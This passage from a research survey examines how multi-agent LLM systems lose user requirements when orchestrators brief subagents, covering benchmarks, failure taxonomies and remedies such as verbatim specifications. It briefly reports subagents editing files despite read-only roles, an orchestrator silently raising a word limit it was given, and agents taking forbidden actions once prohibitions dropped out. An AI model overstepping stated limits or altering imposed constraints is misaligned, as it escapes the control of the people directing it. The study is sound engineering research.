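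Both rules are valid, and which one is more useful depends on what a developer wants to improve. Writing better briefs requires knowing where the condition dropped out, while improving the final check requires knowing who could still have caught it. TraceElephant's human annotators also agreed less on steps than on agents, with first-round scores of 0.64 and 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. So some of what the benchmarks count as model errors may be cases on which people would disagree too.

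### Taxonomies that separate handoffs

Some newer classifications treat delegation as a separate category. In their simulated company, Yu and colleagues found three recurring delegation failures: an agent does not delegate at all, delegates with too little information, or delegates at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Delegating with too little information is close to a handoff loss, but this category does not separate senders that had the missing detail from those that never had it, a distinction the AppSci-Bench audit makes.

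A failure labeled "handoff" may not involve lost information. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a category for coordination and handoff issues that developers reported, but its example is a software fault in which a chain of agents stopped after the first one. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes "unwinnable" delegations, in which the surrounding software prevents a correct agent from succeeding, such as by blocking valid work. MAST doesn't identify such cases, because no agent behaved badly.

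*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures from the point of view of the user who delegated the work. The charity's complaint would fit this scheme, since the charity cares that the prices are wrong, not which agent dropped the condition. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes can interact, which suits someone who has to repair the system.

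*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests the prompts that models write for a team of subagents, so it doesn't have to work backwards from a failed run. It checks whether each piece of information reached the roles that need it and no others. It counts missing information separately from misdirected information, so an incomplete brief is a fault even if the subagent would have guessed correctly. On one task with two parallel handoffs, the 27 models tested sent the two pieces of information to a role that should not have had them 23.7% and 26.6% of the time.

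This approach requires judging what each subagent needs, which is hard to do for prohibitions. PerspectiveGap treats it as a mistake to forbid something so far outside a subagent's task that the subagent would never have considered it. By that standard, the ban on contacting suppliers would be appropriate for a subagent looking up prices, which might well think of sending an email, but would be clutter for one that only converts dollars to euros.

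## Ways to carry requirements through a handoff

The first remedy is to choose carefully what to delegate, because work the orchestrator keeps needs no handoff. Other remedies change the subagent's brief, the orchestrator's training, or how the subagents' results are merged. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, mostly by counting finished tasks rather than checking whether each requirement reached the subagent.

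### Keeping linked decisions together

In the pump comparison, the orchestrator should keep the shared decision about test criteria, but it can easily hand over reading supplier A's price list, which affects nothing else. Garg uses the term *cognitive locality* for the principle that one agent should handle tasks that need the same understanding. In the session that prompted the idea, two of four subagents worked on different files in the same part of a program, and each first had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions. Garg now treats overlapping files as a reason to merge tasks, although this means less work is done in parallel. Garg presents the principle as a belief and has not measured its effect.

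*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly when splitting work helps. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent:* the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
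- *Centralized:* an orchestrator directs subagents and combines their work.
- *Decentralized:* the agents debate with one another.
- *Hybrid:* an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

All the set-ups had the same tools and prompts and a matched reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table compares an orchestrator with subagents to a single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as an increase of about 80%.

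| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks split naturally. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read a company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, which did not split naturally, a single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting.

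Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents, while teams with an orchestrator failed 53.7% of the time. The amplification figure by itself also did not predict performance once the analysis allowed for other differences between the teams.

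Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use an earlier fact they needed in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. They attribute the lower rate to the orchestrator combining the results. They did not trace these omissions to briefs, so the figures don't measure how often requirements were lost in handoffs.

Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The command-line tasks don't fit this rule, because single agents succeeded on well under 45% of them and adding an orchestrator still made results worse. The researchers treat the effect as a tendency rather than a confirmed result, because runs on the same benchmark resemble one another and the study used only six benchmarks.

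*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models by having a lead agent rebuild a program from a working copy whose code it could not read. Each worker saw only its own subtask. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Planning in this task meant finding out how the program behaved. A lead that delegated only the planning, then wrote and tested the code itself, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. When the workers ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, delegated planning still helped, but delegated coding produced worse results than a single agent.

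The best way to divide the work depended on the task. On a second benchmark, where the agents started with a file layout and empty functions, delegating the coding helped most. The linked decisions had already been made and were in files that every worker could open, which may be why the coding could be split safely. That benchmark has only 16 tasks, and Samway and colleagues did not count lost requirements on either benchmark.

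### Delegating the investigation but not the edits

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) uses a similar division to save money. In this harness, built on Claude Code, a strong model leads each task and edits the code, and it delegates investigation and testing to a small model on local hardware. The main tests paired GPT-6.1 Sol with either Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a workstation, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop.

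| Task set | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with Qwen | Solved with MiniCPM | Cost per task (alone, Qwen, MiniCPM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46 of 50 | 46 | 47 | $0.24, $0.11, $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 63 of 75 | 63 | 62 | $0.62, $0.23, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE | 29 of 50 | 29 | 30 | $2.11, $0.70, $0.71 |
| Search questions | 663 of 694 | 663 | not run | $0.091, $0.037, – |

The costs cover only Sol. At commercial prices, Qwen would add about ten cents to a DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the original cost. The typical DeepSWE task also took longer, 38 minutes instead of 25.

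Sol solved 138 of the 175 coding tasks alone, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM. A sample of that size could miss a real loss of a few percentage points. Sol also often had help when it worked "alone", because Claude Code lets it start subagents that run on Sol, and it did so on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks. The experiment therefore compares two ways of delegating and does not show whether delegation itself causes any loss.

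Results with the weaker subagent improved considerably when the lead model had a short standing instruction to delegate investigation and verification, make the code changes itself, and check any reported fact that a fix depended on. Sol and MiniCPM solved 30 of the 50 DeepSWE tasks with the instruction and 22 without it. With Qwen as the subagent, the total rose only from 28 to 29. One likely reason for the gain with MiniCPM is that the lead model had read the user's requirements for the code and wrote the code itself, so MiniCPM rarely had to meet them. Gu and Lin did not test that explanation.

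### What recent models write

Gu and Lin also print the first briefs that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the same task, adding module-loading options to a small programming language. On DeepSWE, Sol's briefs averaged 45 words and Opus 5.5's 130.

Sol's brief lists topics to inspect and asks which files and functions to change, but it doesn't describe the change, so the subagent has to guess what is relevant. Opus 5.5's brief, which the paper abridges, names the folder and asks specific questions, such as where the program looks for a module and whether it keeps loaded modules in a cache. The answers don't depend on the planned change, so the subagent can find them without knowing what the change is.

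The standing instruction told both models to make the code changes themselves, and both turned this into a clear prohibition for their subagents. Sol wrote "Read-only investigation; do not edit," and Opus 5.5 told its subagent not to modify files. The instruction also limited subagents' reports to 150 words. Sol passed that limit on, but Opus 5.5 raised it to 200, perhaps because it judged that its longer list of questions needed more room. The change did no obvious harm, but it shows that a strong model can alter an exact figure at the first handoff. Two briefs from one task can't show how often this happens.

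Telling a subagent in the brief not to edit files may not be enough to stop it. MiniCPM edited source files in 9 of 50 DeepSWE runs, but Gu and Lin do not say whether its briefs in those runs banned editing. Removing the editing tools would be a stronger safeguard, since agents in an earlier experiment never broke a rule when they lacked the tool to do so. However, subagents that test code often need to write short scripts, which removing those tools could also prevent.

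### Passing on the original specification

If software copies a requirement into a file, the orchestrator cannot misquote it. Srivastava and colleagues propose this for AppSci-Bench. The coding subagent would receive the interface specification as a file, so it would no longer depend on the orchestrator to mention `file_data`. It would have only one more short document to read. Srivastava and colleagues plan to adopt the change but have not tested it.

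The researchers did test giving the orchestrator a full written specification at the start, instead of having it ask the business user for requirements. Scores rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 with instructions to test and improve its work, for example, rose from 44.7% to 62.5%. The specification mainly addresses elicitation gaps, since the orchestrator still had to brief its subagent. Each comparison used only three builds per task, and the researchers ran no statistical test.

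The file should contain the original text, because a rewritten version can also contain errors. In the tensor-network project, Lu and colleagues first gave their agents only a review article. This was not enough for the full proof, so they then supplied the original papers. The agents also wrote a 150-page plan, the blueprint, to coordinate their work. Its wording drifted from the formal statements over successive edits, and the team had to add steps to realign the two. For the charity, the harness could save the user's messages in a file that agents can read but not change.

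Delegent's search subagents receive both the original question and their own subtask, so they can compare the two. In the Bochum study, subagents had only the orchestrator's version. Delegent answered as many questions correctly as Sol alone, but Gu and Lin did not test Delegent without the original question, so the benefit of including the question is unknown.

A verbatim record also keeps requirements that have since changed. If the charity first asks for four suppliers and later drops one, the file contains both statements, and the orchestrator still has to specify which statement applies.

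### Standing instructions and binding conditions

A brief can point to a file of standing instructions, as under Garg's rule for skills, or include the file's contents, as in the tensor-network project. A pointer keeps the brief shorter, but the subagent might not open the file. Nobody appears to have measured how the two approaches compare.

Standing instructions should also make clear which agent they address. Gu and Lin put theirs in a CLAUDE.md file, which ordinary Claude Code subagents also load. "Make the code changes yourself" is right only for the lead model, but a subagent could take it as addressed to itself. The paper does not report whether any did.

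The brief can have a separate field for binding conditions. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, restoring an explicit stop status and the other parts of a blocked condition ended forbidden actions. The harness can also block a subagent from starting while the field is empty, but it cannot check whether the orchestrator has filled it in correctly.

Some systems already divide the brief into fields, though not to preserve requirements. *AOrchestra* (2026) uses instruction, context, tools and model, while *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses subgoal, context, tools and budget. In either design, a ban on contacting suppliers would have to go into the general instructions or the context, so the orchestrator could fill in every field and still omit the ban.

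Huang and colleagues advise users to state limits before the work starts, including which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. They base this advice on their findings but have not tested it.

### Two briefs for one pump researcher

A poor brief for the supplier A researcher could read:

> Find out which solar pumps supplier A sells and what they cost, using recent sources. The charity would rather not involve the suppliers at this stage. Keep it to two pages.

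A better one could read:

> List every pump from supplier A that runs off-grid, whatever its power source. Other agents are covering suppliers B and C. The charity's messages are in `request.md`, word for word. If they conflict with this brief, stop and report the conflict. Do not contact the supplier in any way, including by email, web form or chat. Give prices in euros, including delivery, and if the supplier publishes no price, write "no published price". Use only sources from 2026, and give the date of each. For each pump, give the litres per hour at a lift of 20 metres, the length of the warranty and the price of a set of replacement seals. These test criteria are the same for all three suppliers. The charity has not yet given a delivery address, so report the supplier's standard delivery charge and the area it covers. In your report, say whether you met each condition, and list any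 page that would not open. The two-page limit applies to the final comparison, not to your report.

| Poor brief | Better brief | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Solar pumps" | Off-grid, whatever the power source | The subagent does not miss a suitable hand pump because of the orchestrator's guess |
| "What they cost" | Euros, including delivery | The three prices are comparable |
| "Recent sources" | Sources from 2026, with dates | The orchestrator can check the condition from the report |
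| "Would rather not" | A ban, with something to do instead | The subagent cannot weigh the ban against finding a price |
| No test criteria | The list that all three subagents use | The performance figures are comparable |
| Two pages for each subagent | Two pages for the final comparison | The subagent does not cut details to save space |
| No original request | The charity's own messages | The subagent can notice a mistake in the brief |
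| No mention of the address | Marked as open | The orchestrator can ask the charity while the research continues |

The better brief is about 160 words long. The line about the two-page limit is necessary because the subagent can now see that limit in the charity's messages and might apply it to its own report.

No study has tested this combination of fields. The closest test of fuller briefs comes from *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its harness prompts the orchestrator to explain why each subtask matters, what it has established and which leads it has ruled out, and to keep guesses separate from facts. On 200 difficult search questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a basic delegation tool and 57.7% with the full harness. But the full harness also encouraged more delegation and required subagents to cite their sources, so better briefs alone may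 not explain the 7.7-point gain over the basic tool.

### How much of the conversation to send

Sending the whole conversation prevents most omissions and rewording, provided that the harness has not already condensed it. It costs less money than one might expect. Suppose that a conversation contains 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and that a subagent takes 30 steps. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million new input tokens and $0.10 per million tokens that the provider has cached from an earlier step. The conversation would add

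30,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 29 × 30,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 ≈ $0.15

for each subagent. A request of 300 tokens would cost a hundredth of that.

The larger drawback is clutter. Garg describes an orchestrator that checked on a running subagent and got back its full transcript. This added tens of thousands of tokens to the orchestrator's context, and they stayed there for every later step. Copying a long conversation to a subagent clutters the subagent's context in the same way, and earlier results suggest that this hurts weaker models most.

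For the charity, a sensible compromise would be to send the user's messages and leave out search results, logs and abandoned attempts. A full copy is better when the task depends on understanding built up over a long conversation, as with TinyFish's follow-up questions. No study appears to have compared a brief alone, a brief with the user's messages and a full copy on the same tasks.

### Training orchestrators to delegate

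Training can teach a model to delegate well with less reliance on instructions. This takes far more resources than writing a better brief, and only people who can train the model can do it. Lan and colleagues recorded models working under the SearchSwarm harness, kept the orchestrator runs that ended in a correct answer, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Before training, that model never started a subagent, even under the harness. After training, its score on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, rose from 43.4% to 68.1%.

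Part of that gain is unrelated to handoffs. With subagents switched off, the trained model scored 52.0% on a sample of the questions and the original scored 43.5%. Training runs were also selected by their final answers, not their briefs, so a run could still serve as a good example if the orchestrator left out a condition and the subagent guessed it correctly.

Other training methods reward related goals. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards task performance, low cost and "completeness", which means that a plan is well formed and executable, not that it covers every requirement. Puppeteer, a 2025 system described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, trains its orchestrator on the team's final result. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* adds feedback from the subagents, from which an orchestrator might learn more about what a brief lacked.

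*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) observes that this kind of research mainly trains orchestrators to decide when to delegate and to whom. The paper focuses instead on what each subagent should be allowed to use. None of the rewards described here measures how many of the user's conditions reached the subagents that needed them. *Lost in Delegation* suggests that targeted training might stop orchestrators from adding unsupported details to briefs, but does not test this.

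### Checking the merged result

An agent that has the original request can check the merged result against it to catch requirements that every brief missed. This requires reading both at least once more. Such checks helped in ChatDev and ArcticSwarm, though the ChatDev test was small.

In the SearchSwarm harness, the orchestrator's instructions require it to confirm every condition in the question before answering and to name any it could not confirm. In one example, the question gave seven clues to an Australian motorway. Three subagents proposed the Coomera Connector, but the orchestrator found that the clue about the builders did not quite fit. It used two more subagents to check the builders and the funding before accepting the answer. Lan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the harness and did not measure the rule's effect separately.

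Lu and colleagues used an automated reviewer that compared the formal theorem with both the blueprint and the original papers, to check that the agents had not added stronger assumptions. Human reviewers still found problems, so giving a reviewer the right text does not guarantee a reliable check.

The orchestrator also has to wait for its subagents. In Samway and colleagues' tests, an orchestrator that kept working while its subagents ran often used partial results or finished before the subagents did. It scored about six points lower than one that waited. More detailed instructions, including one to collect every report first, closed the gap. They also raised the running time from 1.4 to 3.1 times that of a single agent, though some of the extra time went to other work the instructions required.

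### Remedies by point of loss

| Where the requirement drops out | Remedy | What researchers have tested | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user never states it | Get a written specification, or ask | Higher scores with a full specification in AppSci-Bench | A statistical test on more builds |
| Condensing removes it from the conversation | Save the user's messages in a file | Restoring lost prohibitions stopped violations by single agents | Any test with an orchestrator |
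| The split leaves a shared decision to nobody | Keep linked decisions with one agent | Task success under different divisions of work (Kim and colleagues, Samway and colleagues) | A count of lost requirements |
| The brief leaves it out | Attach the specification and standing instructions | Nothing directly; Srivastava and colleagues plan a test | Loss rates with and without the file |
| The brief rewords it | Include the user's own words | Delegent's search version does so, without a comparison | The same system with the words removed |
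| The brief makes it sound optional | Give it its own field with a clear stop status | Repaired handoffs in an experiment designed to weaken conditions | Ordinary briefs |
| The subagent guesses | Mark open points and allow questions | A separate model that asked questions between agents improved accuracy slightly | Whether subagents ask about a missing condition |
| The report hides a failure | Require the subagent to report it | Opposite effects on two models, possibly due to chance | A larger test |
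| The merge ignores the request | Wait for every report, then check the result against the request | Gains in ChatDev and ArcticSwarm | Tests with long requests and prohibitions |
| Several of these points | Train the orchestrator | Higher search scores in SearchSwarm | Training that rewards complete briefs |
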